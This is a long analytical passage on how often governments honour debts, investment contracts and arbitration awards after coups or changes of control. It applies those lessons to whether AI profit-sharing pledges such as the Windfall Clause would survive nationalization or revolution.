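Yet defaults were most common in the 1930s and 1980s, while expropriations peaked in the 1970s. Tomz and Wright offer two explanations. Defaulting may do little harm to a government's relations with investors other than its lenders, in which case it has no reason to default and expropriate at the same time. Or governments may have taken whichever kind of foreign investment was more available. Foreign-owned firms made up a larger share of foreign investment in developing countries in the 1970s, and loans made up a larger share by the early 1980s.

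Among developing countries, Eden and colleagues find that default and expropriation happen in the same countries in the long run but are unrelated in the short run. Defaults tend to follow rapid borrowing and slow growth, and a country that defaults is not much more likely to do so again soon. Expropriation has no clear connection with growth, the quality of policy or the amount of foreign investment. It is less common under right-wing governments, and it tends to continue once it has started.

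A lender should therefore look mainly at the country's finances, while a mine owner should look at the government's politics and whether it has recently seized another owner's mine. A recent default is little help in predicting seizures over the next few years, although seizures are more likely in countries with a long history of defaults.

### Mines in the Sahel

In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, soldiers took power in Mali in 2020 and again in 2021, in Burkina Faso twice in 2022, and in Niger in 2023. All three military governments later took over foreign-owned mines.

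Mali wanted the Canadian company Barrick to accept a new mining code that gave the state more of the revenue from the Loulo-Gounkoto gold mines. In late 2024 it detained four Barrick employees, and in January 2025 it removed about three tonnes of gold from the site. A court put the mines under a temporary administrator that June. In November Barrick announced a settlement that released its staff and gave it back control of the mines, and it dropped its arbitration claim.

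Niger went further and in June 2025 nationalized Somaïr, a uranium company in which the French state-controlled firm Orano held about 63 per cent. Orano had already lost operational control and had begun arbitration.

In 2023, the London-listed company Endeavour agreed to sell two gold mines in Burkina Faso, Boungou and Wahgnion, for more than $300 million. After a dispute between Endeavour and the buyer, the state took over the mines under a settlement in August 2024 and agreed to pay Endeavour $60 million and a royalty.

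Tomz and Wright would count all three as expropriations, because their definition covers nationalization, temporary control, forced sales and forced changes to contracts, whether or not the government pays. But the owners fared very differently. Barrick got its mines back on worse terms, Endeavour received some money, and Orano had a legal claim.

Past behavior did not predict these cases well. In Tomz and Wright's list, Mali had neither defaulted nor expropriated by 2004, Burkina Faso had only defaulted, and Niger had done both. Timing also complicates estimates, because the takeovers came roughly two to four years after the last coup in each country. A study covering only the twelve months after each coup would have missed them all.

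Counting defaults can mislead, as the debts of the same governments show. Mali missed payments in 2022 and Niger in 2023, after their neighbours imposed sanctions that cut them off from the regional central bank and financial market. Neither government had disowned the debt, and both paid their arrears after the sanctions ended. Burkina Faso faced no such financial sanctions and kept paying. A researcher would record two defaults after three sets of coups, although the countries differed mainly in how their neighbours treated them.

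High prices probably encouraged the seizures. Gold rose from around $1,800 an ounce in 2022 to more than $3,000 in 2025, which made every government's share look small next to the companies'. Elected governments were tempted too. In April 2025 Ghana refused to renew the South African company Gold Fields' expiring lease on the Damang mine, though it soon agreed to a temporary one. Ghana's neighbours, by contrast, broke agreements that still had years to run.

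Three countries chosen because they seized mines can't show how often military governments do so. A better sample is the seven African countries where soldiers took power between 2020 and 2023, which include Chad, Guinea, Sudan and Gabon as well as those three. Chad nationalized the oil assets of the British company Savannah Energy in 2023. Guinea took away an Emirati company's bauxite licence in 2025 and gave it to a state firm, saying the company had not built a promised refinery. Gabon bought a foreign-owned oil producer instead, and Sudan fell into civil war. By the end of 2025, five of the seven had taken over some foreign mining or oil asset, at least for a time.

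That proportion is strikingly high, but with only seven cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to nine-tenths. The figure also comes from poor countries with valuable minerals during a boom, so it would be a mistake to use it for a country with little to seize. It measures the chance that a government will take at least one asset over several years, which is higher than the chance that it will take a particular mine.

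### Building an estimate

1. Define the event and the period. "Misses a payment within three years" is something one can count, while "breaks its promises" is not.
2. Find a rate for similar countries. Leave out years when a country was already in default, and check whether the sample includes countries where nothing happened.
3. Adjust for the kind of change. Make no adjustment for an ordinary election. For a coup or revolt, try both a doubling of the risk and a fourfold increase in the odds.
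4. Decide how long the extra risk lasts. The studies of coups and irregular leaders give little reason to assume that it lasts as long as the new ruler does.
5. Consider the particular government. Ask whether its supporters differ from its predecessor's, whether it has seized anything already, and what outsiders could withhold. Keep these adjustments modest, since the starting rate may already reflect some of them.
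6. Convert the answer to the event that matters, for example from default to repudiation.
7. Give a range, and say which assumption does most to widen it.

Suppose soldiers have just taken power in a country that is paying its debts, and similar countries start a default in 3 per cent of years. Without a coup, the chance of a default within three years would be about 9 per cent. If the coup doubles the risk for one year only, the chance is about 12 per cent. If it quadruples the odds in each of the three years, the chance is about 30 per cent.

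The starting rate is also uncertain. If it could be anywhere from 2 to 5 per cent, the range widens to between 8 and 44 per cent. A forecaster who must give one number might choose 20 per cent, but should show the range beside it, because a creditor who could tolerate an 8 per cent chance of default might not tolerate one of 44 per cent.

Repudiation is much less likely than default. If between one in fifty and one in ten defaults involve a government that disowns the debt, the chance of repudiation over three years is between about 0.2 and 4 per cent. Those fractions are guesses, and this last step is the weakest in the calculation.

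### What the data leave out

Nobody has compiled a standard list of repudiations to match the lists of defaults. To compile one, researchers would have to read what each new government said as well as record what it paid, and decide how to classify a government that denied a debt and then settled it.

The lists of expropriations leave out some that followed revolutions. Tomz and Wright call their database preliminary, and its country table puts China, Poland and Czechoslovakia among the countries that never expropriated, although communist governments nationalized foreign firms in all three in the 1940s and 1950s. The table also covers only countries where Americans had direct investments, so it can miss countries where none of the foreign owners were American.

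A count of completed seizures also misses threats that won concessions from investors. In one set of 34 disputes in which investors feared expropriation, none ended in an expropriation claim, usually because the government changed its position. Most of these governments worried about their reputations or were under pressure from the IMF, the World Bank or powerful states. Some investors may still have given up money or control to keep their projects. The count also includes a seizure in full even if the owners were well paid for it, as some of the Mexican oil companies may have been.

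The largest gap in the data is on promises that are neither debts nor investments. The studies of alliances cover one kind, but no comparable data show how often new rulers keep a predecessor's pledge to give money away. Anyone estimating how likely such a pledge is to be kept has to use the rate for debt defaults or seizures, and should allow a wider range than they would for either of those.

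## Choosing terms meant to bind a later government

Investors who fear a change of government can ask for terms that make it harder for the next government to refuse to honor the agreement, and a government that wants its promise to last can offer them. Most of these terms change which law applies or who decides a dispute, and a few change who holds the money.

### Foreign law and waivers of immunity

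When a state borrows under its own law, its parliament can change the loan's terms. In February 2012 the Greek parliament passed an act that let a two-thirds majority of bondholders, by value, impose new terms on the rest. The act covered only bonds under Greek law, which made up most of the debt. Holders of about €6.4 billion of bonds under foreign law refused the exchange, and Greece paid them in full.

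A government bond under English or New York law usually includes a clause in which the state accepts the jurisdiction of the local courts and waives its immunity. Argentina had agreed to such terms before it defaulted in 2001. Most holders later exchanged their bonds for new ones worth roughly 30 cents on the dollar. To discourage the others from waiting for a better offer, Argentina's congress passed a "Lock Law" in 2005 that forbade the government to make one. The law had no force in New York, where several hedge funds won judgments for the full amount. Collecting the money was harder, and one of these funds tried and failed to keep the navy ship in Ghana.

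In 2012 the New York judge Thomas Griesa ordered Argentina to pay these holdouts whenever it paid the holders of the new bonds, and he forbade banks to help it pay the new bondholders alone. President Cristina Kirchner's government defaulted again in 2014 rather than comply. Mauricio Macri succeeded her in December 2015 and wanted to borrow abroad. Congress repealed the Lock Law, and in April 2016 Argentina sold $16.5 billion of bonds and paid $9.3 billion to holdouts. The old terms preserved the holdouts' claims for more than 14 years, but Argentina paid them only after voters elected a government that needed new loans.

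### Stabilization clauses and Texaco v. Libya

A *stabilization clause* is a promise not to change the law that governs a contract. Older clauses freeze the law as it stood when the parties signed, or bar the state from altering the contract without the investor's consent. Many newer ones allow the state to change the law if it compensates the investor for the loss. A local court might follow the new law anyway, so investors usually ask for arbitration abroad as well.

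Libya used the older kind of clause. It granted two American oil companies, Texaco Overseas Petroleum and California Asiatic, 14 concessions between 1955 and 1968, according to a digest kept by ICSID, the World Bank's arbitration centre. Libya was a kingdom until army officers led by Muammar Qadhafi overthrew King Idris in September 1969.

Quimbee's *Texaco Overseas Petroleum Co. v. Libya* dates the nationalization decrees to 1 September 1973 and 11 February 1974. The first took 51 per cent of the companies' rights and property, and the second took the rest. Libya refused to arbitrate or to appoint an arbitrator. In that event, the contracts allowed the president of the International Court of Justice to appoint a sole arbitrator. He chose René-Jean Dupuy, a French professor, who issued his award in January 1977.

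Dupuy first asked which law governed the contracts. They applied Libyan law only where it agreed with international law, and general principles of law otherwise. He concluded that Libya could not end the contracts simply by changing its own law.

Libya had argued in a memorandum that nationalization was an act of sovereignty. Dupuy accepted that states may nationalize. But he reasoned that a state also uses its sovereignty when it promises an investor not to alter a contract for a fixed period, so it cannot later cite sovereignty to justify breaking that promise.

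Dupuy then considered the United Nations resolutions on natural resources. A 1974 resolution left compensation largely to each state's own law, but most of the rich countries whose firms invested abroad had not voted for it. He gave more weight to the 1962 resolution, which had support from both rich and poor countries. It left the argument over the Hull formula open but said that states should observe their investment agreements in good faith.

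He ordered *restitution*, meaning that Libya had to restore the concessions and perform the contracts. Other arbitrators rejected this remedy in cases over very similar Libyan concessions. In a 1973 award, the tribunal held that BP was entitled only to damages. In *LIAMCO v. Libya*, an American company asked for its concessions back or, failing that, for about $208 million. The tribunal held that restitution was impossible and awarded about $80 million.

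Libya kept the oilfields it had taken from Texaco and its partner. By the usual account, it agreed in September 1977 to give them crude oil worth $152 million over 15 months, and they dropped the case. The clause had not stopped a revolutionary government from taking the fields, but it helped the companies win an award they could bargain with. Libya also had its own reasons to settle, since it wanted to keep selling oil to the West.

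A later tribunal read such clauses more narrowly. In 1977 Kuwait ended a 60-year concession it had granted in 1948 to Aminoil, an American company. According to the award in Trans-Lex's *Ad-Hoc-Award, Kuwait v. The American Independent Oil Company (AMINOIL)*, most of the arbitrators thought that a promise never to nationalize was so serious that a state would have to make it expressly, and probably for a fairly short period. They found no such promise and awarded Aminoil about $180 million. Investors can therefore expect a stabilization clause to make a seizure more expensive for the state, but not to prevent it.

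### Arbitration and the Yukos awards

Arbitration takes a dispute away from the state's own courts, and treaties require courts in other countries to enforce the result. Under the New York Convention of 1958, those courts may refuse on a few grounds, such as public policy. The ICSID Convention allows them no such grounds, but it leaves in place each country's rules on the immunity of state property (ICSID 2024), so a state can keep its property even after losing at every stage.

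Russia has done roughly that. In 1994 Boris Yeltsin's government signed the Energy Charter Treaty, which lets foreign investors bring claims against states. Under Vladimir Putin, the authorities used enormous tax demands to bankrupt the oil company Yukos between 2003 and 2006. According to *Final verdict in the 'Yukos case'* (2025), from the Polish research centre OSW, the aims were to punish Yukos's main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, and to transfer the company's assets to the state company Rosneft.

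In July 2014 a tribunal in The Hague awarded just over $50 billion to three companies that held shares in Yukos. Mondaq's *Latest Development In The USD 50 Billion Yukos Saga* calls this the largest sum ever awarded in investment treaty arbitration. Russia objected that it had never ratified the treaty. A Dutch court annulled the awards in 2016, an appeal court restored them in 2020, and the Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge on 17 October 2025. By then Russia owed more than $65 billion, including interest.

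The shareholders have also been winning in England. *The Yukos Saga Continues* (Rogers, Beale and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Court of Appeal rejected Russia's claim to immunity in February 2025. On 2 March 2026 Mr Justice Bright dismissed Russia's argument that the former owners had acquired Yukos corruptly, writing that "Litigation of this kind is not a moral beauty contest." He did refuse to enforce about $50 million in legal costs. Russia appealed, and in October 2026 the Court of Appeal ordered Russia to put up nearly £1 million as security because there was a "real risk" that it would not pay if it lost, according to *Russia Must Put Up Security In $50B Yukos Award Suit* (Simson, 2026).

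Progress in the United States has been slower. In December 2025 an appeals court in Washington sent the case back to the trial court without settling whether Russia had immunity, as Michelman & Robinson's *D.C. Circuit Clears Way for $50 Billion Yukos Enforcement to Resume* explains. The trial judge has since put the case on hold, according to Dreid's *DC Judge Pauses Decade-Old $50B Yukos-Russia Award Suit* (2026).

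The shareholders have collected almost nothing. OSW lists two successes: a €1.6 million sale of Russian trademarks, including vodka brands, in the Netherlands in 2024, and the seizure of a plot of land in London. The sale raised about 3 cents for every $1,000 owed. Russia's central bank has far more money abroad, which Western governments froze in 2022, but central bank property has special legal protection. Associated Press' *Dutch Supreme Court rejects Russia’s final appeal in $50B Yukos case* (2025) quotes the shareholders' representative promising to pursue Russian state assets worldwide.

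### How often states pay investment awards

Yukos is an extreme case. ICSID's own study covers 151 awards of damages made by the end of 2021. In 66 per cent of them, the loser paid voluntarily or the two sides settled. ICSID also puts the share of awards satisfied at 97 per cent, but this excludes 40 awards whose outcome was unknown or pending, or which the winner had not tried to enforce. With those 40 included, 108 of the 151 awards, or 72 per cent, are known to have been satisfied.

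Strain, Lie and colleagues (2024), in *Compliance politics and international investment disputes*, used public evidence and included awards from outside ICSID. They found full or partial payment in 101 cases and clear refusal in only 10. Courts or review panels had annulled 17 awards, and the outcome of another 108 was unknown. Excluding the annulled awards, the true payment rate could be between 46 per cent, if none of the unknown awards was paid, and 95 per cent, if all were. An earlier survey of 170 cases, cited in *Non-Compliance with Investment Arbitration Awards*, found payment in half and no information on 51.

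ICSID's 72 per cent is probably the best current estimate, as a rough minimum for its own awards. Some of those winners may have received less than the full sum, because ICSID counted a partial payment as success if the winner said it was satisfied. Strain and colleagues find that an award often starts a new round of bargaining. Mongolia settled an $80 million award for $70 million. Pakistan resolved an $845 million award without paying money, partly by releasing ships it had detained. Neither study separates governments that broke a promise themselves from governments that inherited the dispute.

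Payment rates also differ a great deal between countries. In Strain and colleagues' data, Argentina had paid 83 per cent of the awards against it. It still ranks fifth among the worst payers in Wolters Kluwer's *Spain Tops the Ranking as the Most Non-Compliant State*, because that ranking uses the number and value of unpaid awards, and Argentina has lost unusually many cases.

Spain comes first, although it is a rich democracy. It attracted investors in solar and wind power with generous subsidies, which later governments cut. Daily Jus' *2025 Arbitration Year in Review Spain* (2026) counts 27 losses in 52 cases and between 15 and 24 unpaid awards, worth about $1.5 billion. Spain has a legal excuse most states lack, because the European Commission treats payment to investors from other EU countries as illegal state aid. According to The Global Legal Post's *Investors using media to pressurise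 states into paying $83bn*, Spain made its first payment, $32 million, to an American company that had been pursuing it in several courts.

### Revenues pledged to creditors

A state can promise creditors the income from a particular tax or export. If the state's own officials collect the money, a new government can tell them to stop handing it over. Spain had pledged Cuban customs duties to its bondholders, but the pledge became worthless once Spain lost the island.

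A pledge of revenue is stronger if someone other than the borrowing government collects the money. Imperial China had secured several foreign loans on its customs duties. Foreigners ran the customs service, but they only assessed the duties, and Chinese officials received the money. When revolution broke out in 1911, the service's British head, Francis Aglen, arranged for the duties to go straight into foreign banks, which paid the bondholders first. China kept paying these loans through years of civil war, until 1939, when Japan held most of the ports. The Hukuang railway bonds, secured on provincial taxes that Chinese officials controlled, did worse. But the customs arrangement depended on foreign gunboats, and it did not survive the Communist victory in 1949.

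Chad accepted a peaceful version of such terms in return for World Bank support for an oil pipeline. The buyers paid into an account in London, and a 1999 law reserved a tenth of the state's direct oil income for future generations. Chad's parliament abolished that reserve at the end of 2005. The bank suspended its loans, which also froze the London account, and the two sides compromised. In 2008 Chad repaid the bank early, which ended the bank's control over the money, and the Chadians who were supposed to benefit had no claim of their own.

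### The Iran–United States Claims Tribunal

Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, nine months after the revolution. President Jimmy Carter then froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. American companies were already suing over property the new government had taken and over contracts from the Shah's time, and many had obtained court orders against the frozen money.

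The two governments made a deal through Algeria in January 1981. Iran released its American hostages, and the United States released the assets and stopped the lawsuits. More than $5 billion of the money went to repay or secure bank loans. Another $1 billion went into a *Security Account* at a Dutch bank, under the control of Algeria's central bank. A new tribunal in The Hague would decide the claims, and Americans who won would receive their money from the account without needing Iran's consent to each payment or having to look for Iranian property.

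The agreement also required Iran to refill the account, according to the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. When the balance fell below $500 million, the Dutch bank had to give notice, and Iran's central bank then had to top it up. Iran could use interest on the account to do this. Iran complied until November 1992 and then stopped, arguing that it owed nothing more while the account could cover future awards. In December 2000 the tribunal held that Iran had broken its obligation.

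Claimants were still well protected. The tribunal has finished more than 3,900 cases, according to *The Latest Award from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal* (Schwebel and Teitelbaum, 2017). American claimants have won more than $2.5 billion by the US State Department's count. In 1990 Iran also paid a lump sum to settle claims of less than $250,000 each. An American commission examined 3,066 of these and upheld 1,066. The US Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* shows that the successful claimants received all their principal and about 35 per cent of their interest.

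Iran also stood to gain, because the tribunal could hear its claims against the United States. One claim concerned money that the Shah's government had paid into an American trust fund for weapons. In 2016 the United States agreed to return the money with $1.3 billion in interest, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (2016).

Few claimants can expect such good terms. The United States had already frozen the money and could bargain with it, whereas most governments would have to agree to put their own money into a fund. Whoever holds the fund also needs to be trustworthy. Britain, for example, held the Baltic states' gold and used it to pay its own citizens.

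### Comparing the devices

| Device | What the later government must do to escape | Who can respond | What it may lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign law with a waiver of immunity | Stop paying, and keep its property away from foreign courts | Creditors, through those courts | Commercial property abroad; the ability to borrow there |
| Stabilization clause | Change the law anyway | The investor, usually through arbitration | Compensation, perhaps more than it would otherwise owe |
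| International arbitration | Ignore the award | The winner, in any country that will enforce it | Commercial property abroad; some foreign investment |
| Revenue pledged but collected at home | Tell its officials to keep the money | The creditor | Little more than after an ordinary default |
| Revenue collected abroad | Repay the lender, find other buyers or replace the collector | The lender or whoever controls the account | Money already in the account; perhaps new loans |
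| Fund held by a third party | Persuade the holder to return the money | The holder, by paying the beneficiaries as agreed | Nothing more, unless it also promised to refill the fund |

### Money out of reach

The first three devices make refusal unlawful, but a government that refuses still has the money and may decide to accept the consequences. A fund abroad can pay the beneficiaries even if the new government does nothing, and the government, rather than the beneficiaries, has to go to court.

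In the refusal condition used earlier, legal devices raise *P*, what a government loses by refusing, while a fund lowers *b*, the payment it still has to make. A government with an output of 100 and a *P* of only 0.03 would refuse to pay 20. If its predecessor had already put 18 into a fund, it would probably pay the remaining 2, and the beneficiaries would receive 18 even if it refused.

The protection covers only money already in the fund. Iran's duty to refill the Security Account was an ordinary promise, and Iran eventually broke it. A fund is also expensive, because a government that sets aside 18 today cannot spend it on anything else. Nobody can set aside wealth that does not exist yet, which is a particular problem for pledges to share wealth from AI.

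### The democratic objection

Voters change governments to change policies, so it seems wrong for a defeated government to keep deciding them. The objection is stronger if nobody elected the old rulers, as in Libya. Terms meant to bind a later government can also influence a legislature before any tribunal rules. In May 2020 Peru's parliament suspended road tolls during the pandemic, and foreign-owned toll companies reportedly threatened arbitration, according to Rao. The government challenged the law in Peru's constitutional court, which struck it down that August.

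The practical argument for the continuity rule is that lenders would stay away without it. That justifies making later voters pay if they change the terms, but not forbidding the change, and a clause that freezes a country's labour or environmental law for fifty years comes close to forbidding it. Compensation is therefore a better remedy than Dupuy's restitution, since it lets a new government take the oilfield if it is willing to pay. But the compensation must be an amount the country can afford, or the government will have little freedom to change course.

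The objection is weakest against a fund that a government fills from its own revenue. That government's voters bear the cost, as they would if it had spent the money on a bridge, and later voters lose only the chance to spend the money themselves. The objection is stronger against a pledge of future revenue, because the people who make the promise do not have to pay for it. Such a pledge is easier to defend if an elected legislature approved it in public, it ends on a fixed date, and it allows payments to be postponed in an emergency. Each of these terms makes it easier for a later government to avoid paying, so the people relying on the pledge have to accept some extra risk in exchange for its legitimacy.

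## Judging whether an AI sharing pledge would survive

No large AI sharing pledge has fallen due yet, so there is no payment record. Judging a pledge requires reading its terms and then asking, for each way control might change, which obligations would legally pass to the new controller and what that controller would gain by paying.

### The Windfall Clause

The most detailed proposal, *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), is for AI companies to commit by contract to donate part of their profits if these ever become enormous. The rates would rise in steps, like those of an income tax, as a company's profit grows relative to gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

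| Part of the year's profit, as a share of gross world product | Share donated |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1 per cent | Nothing |
| 0.1 to 1 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 1 to 10 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Above 10 per cent | 50 per cent |

Suppose a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when the world produces $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). It owes nothing on the first $268 billion of profit, $24 billion on the next $2.4 trillion and $464 billion on the rest. The total, $488 billion, is a little under a tenth of its profit.

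Such a promise is cheap to make while the profits are unlikely. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, a shorter version of the proposal, imagined a company with a 1 per cent chance of owing that sum every year. They put the present cost at about $650 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate donor gave in cash in 2015. The low expected cost would let directors sign without failing their shareholders. Companies will therefore be less willing to sign as the profits become more likely.

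The company would make its promise to a *distributor*, an organization that receives the money and spends it for the public good. The distributor could sue if the company did not pay. O'Keefe and his co-authors argue that American courts would enforce the promise even if the distributor gave nothing in return, because those courts have traditionally favoured promises to charities. Shareholders would have about three years after the signing to challenge the promise. The people the money is meant to help could normally sue only if the contract gave them that right.

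The 2020 proposal treats state control mainly as a political risk to the company. Huge private profits could create pressure to tax or expropriate AI companies, which gives them a reason to promise to share profits before that happens. But signing might also convince politicians that a company expects to become immensely rich, which could make it a target for nationalization. Neither point establishes who would pay the distributor after a takeover.

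No leading developer is publicly known to have signed such a clause. *Towards a Worldwide, Wateright Windfall Clause* began to examine whether it would work in common-law countries other than the United States, but its author shelved the project in 2023. By 2026 politicians and companies were mostly discussing the idea of giving the public shares in the companies instead.

### What AI developers have promised

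OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, once had something close to a windfall clause. Its first outside investors could earn at most 100 times their money, as O'Keefe and colleagues describe. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit that controlled the company.

In October 2025 OpenAI replaced its cap on investors' returns with ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and a right to more shares if their value rises steeply. Whether the public lost by this depends on how much profit OpenAI makes. The foundation's shares are worth a great deal even at ordinary profits, when the cap would have yielded nothing, but at extreme profits the cap would have yielded much more. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, negotiated conditions before they let the change go ahead. They can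 also act if the foundation misuses its assets, which members of the public generally cannot do.

The pledges at Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, are largely personal. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all its co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. A nationalization would not release the co-founders from their pledges, but if the state paid them little compensation, 80 per cent of it might be a small sum. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said, when announcing these arrangements, what would happen to the pledges if the state took over the company.

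### Promises between states

States have so far made only loose commitments to share the benefits of AI. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution, sponsored by the United States, that encouraged countries to help poorer ones benefit from the technology. The resolution is not legally binding. In February 2025, weeks after a new president took office, the United States declined to sign a declaration on inclusive AI at a summit in Paris.

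In 2024, O'Keefe proposed something firmer than a pledge, an agreement under which the United States and its allies would share the benefits of advanced AI with countries that accept common safety rules. Such an agreement would bind its members even if their governments changed, but one member could sue another only if the agreement named a court or arbitrators.

The closest existing model is Article 82 of the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which requires most states that extract oil or minerals from their continental shelf more than 200 nautical miles offshore to share some of the proceeds with other countries. The share starts at 1 per cent of the value of production in a site's sixth year and reaches 7 per cent in the twelfth. Governments agreed to this before they knew which of them would find anything, much as they would have to for an AI agreement.

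The United States helped negotiate that convention under three presidents. A fourth, Ronald Reagan, refused to sign it, chiefly because of its separate rules on mining the deep seabed. A new government can abandon a sharing agreement most easily if its predecessor had not finished negotiating it.

| Pledge | Who is bound | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause | A company that signs, with its subsidiaries if the contract covers them | The distributor |
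| OpenAI Foundation's shares | OpenAI, as it would be to any shareholder | The foundation; two state attorneys general |
| Anthropic founders' pledges | The founders personally | Probably nobody, until they transfer the money |
| 2024 UN resolution | Nobody | Nobody |
| Treaty on sharing AI income | The states that join | Other members, if the treaty names a court or arbitrators |

### How governments could take control

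By late November 2026 no government had taken over a leading American developer. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, argues that nationalization has nevertheless begun, because it usually starts with equity stakes, subsidies, export controls and national-security vetoes. That uses the word too broadly, since a government that buys a company's services does not own it. But these earlier steps matter to anyone relying on a pledge, because a state can gain the power to redirect a company's profits well before it owns the company.

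The American government has shown most interest in shares. It took 10 per cent of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025. Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* reports that the stake's value had risen from $10 billion to $50 billion by mid-2026, and that officials had held early talks with AI companies about voluntarily ceding shares. President Trump said the idea was "almost" a partnership with the American public. In July OpenAI was considering giving the government 5 per cent, according to Chivers's *OpenAI considers giving US government 5% stake* (2026). That stake would be worth $62.5 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation given in Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026).

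Senator Bernie Sanders wants far more. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) describes his plan as a one-time 50 per cent tax on certain companies, payable in stock. A public fund would hold the shares, have votes and board seats, and pay dividends to citizens. On the same valuation, OpenAI alone would hand over $625 billion in stock.

A government can also give a company orders without owning it. Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), a partisan account, reports that the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models in June 2026. Anthropic could not check its users' citizenship, so it blocked everyone. The company says it had about 90 minutes' warning. Such an order can eliminate the profits a company has pledged to share, even though the pledge remains in force.

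The Defense Production Act lets the government put its own orders ahead of a company's other customers. Horowitz's opinion column *The AI boom has a debt problem. Washington has a bailout problem* cites a Washington Post report that Pentagon officials discussed using the act to pressure the board of Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI. The act does not give the government a general power to seize companies, and Congress let its original provisions for requisitioning property lapse in 1953, a year after the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without Congress's authority. An outright takeover of an AI developer would probably need a new law.

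Some people want the state to build advanced AI itself. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. According to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that it might be better if a government project built AI with general abilities like a person's, though he did not think this very likely. A state project could recruit the AI companies' staff and take over their computers without taking on the companies themselves or anything they had promised.

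Some people have also openly called for nationalization, including Ackerman (2026) in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*. The bills under discussion in Congress are milder. Freedom Bunker reports that before the November elections, which the Democrats won, senators from both parties were negotiating a power to block the release of unsafe models.

The accord that Trump and six technology executives signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is a separate matter. It is voluntary and not legally enforceable, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* explains, although Trump called it "morally binding". The companies agreed to safety controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the terms reported in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* neither transfer control to the state nor promise anyone a share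 of the wealth.

### A company's pledge after nationalization

An AI company's pledge, like any firm's, survives in law if the state takes the company's shares, but it is worth little if the state moves the models, chips and staff to a new agency.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a similar danger, in which a company sells its AI to a buyer that never signed the clause. They answer that a sale at full value would not cheat the distributor, because the price would count as profit and the company would have to donate part of it. A forced sale removes this protection, since a government can pay far less than the assets are worth. In the 2060 example, compensation of $268 billion or less would trigger no donation.

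Under American law, the federal government must pay just compensation when it takes property, and the Supreme Court has treated contract rights as property. But the distributor would have to show that the government took the contract and did not merely make it worthless. In the First World War the government requisitioned a steelmaker's entire output of steel plate, and a firm called Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of it. The Supreme Court held in 1923 that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and not the contract. A government that took an AI developer's models could likewise argue that it had not taken the pledge. It would find this harder to argue if it cancelled the pledge by name, as Britain did with Northern Rock's covenant.

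The state's motive for stopping the payments grows with its stake. Ignoring tax, a government that owned 5 per cent of the company in the 2060 example would bear about $24 billion of the $488 billion donation. With 50 per cent, it would bear $244 billion and probably have the votes to fight the claim. A small stake without votes gives the state little reason or power to interfere. But stakes can grow, and Trump has said of Intel that he "should have asked for more".

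A new owner might also keep sharing but change who receives the money. The Windfall Clause would ideally help people everywhere, whereas Sanders and Trump both talk about returns for Americans. If Congress nationalized a developer to pay citizens a dividend, voters could reasonably feel that the company's promise to share had been kept, even if a distributor working in Malawi received nothing. The foreign part of a pledge is therefore much less secure than the domestic part, even under a government that believes in sharing.

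### A state's pledge after a coup or revolution

Suppose an elected government that controls advanced AI promises poorer countries 5 per cent of the income from it, and the army then overthrows the government. Under the continuity rule, a promise made by treaty still binds the state, and one made by clear public declaration probably does too. If the promise was made by domestic statute, the new rulers can repeal the statute.

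Beneficiaries have a stronger case against withdrawal of the pledge once payments have started. For example, a country that has hired nurses because it was counting on the money can show that it relied on the promise.

The pledge's beneficiaries still need somewhere to bring a claim. The United States ended its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, after Nicaragua had sued it, and the People's Republic of China has never accepted it. These are the two states most likely to control advanced AI, so unless the pledge itself sends disputes to a court or arbitrators, the beneficiaries could have a valid claim that no tribunal can hear.

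The new rulers' motives are harder to predict than those of an ordinary junta. A junta usually needs loans, trade and tax revenue, and it honors some old obligations to get them. A junta that inherits a hugely productive AI industry may need much less outside help. Its supporters will want the pledged money, and it may not expect to last long enough to benefit from a reputation for keeping promises.

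The new government may still need chips from abroad. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest details. Governments that control these supplies could threaten to withhold them, unless the new rulers had already built their own. But most of the countries with this leverage would not be the ones receiving the payments. After a coup in a country with advanced AI, they would probably ask first for assurances about weapons.

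A revolution might lead a country to share more at home but less abroad. If people revolt because a few owners have kept the gains from AI, the new government will have to distribute them more widely. It could easily describe payments to foreigners as a bargain struck by the old elite. The Bolsheviks made a similar distinction between small Russian savers and foreign lenders.

### A treaty after a break-up

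Suppose a federation has promised by treaty to share its AI income and then splits in two. The 1978 convention would normally keep both new states bound, but because that rule is disputed, the treaty's other parties would be wise to get each new state's signature.

A pledge of a flat percentage is easier than a debt to divide between successor states, because each can pay the same percentage of what it earns. A federation that earns $5 trillion and owes 5 per cent pays $250 billion. If it splits into two states that earn $2.5 trillion each, they pay the same total at the same rate and need not argue over whether to divide the obligation by population or output.

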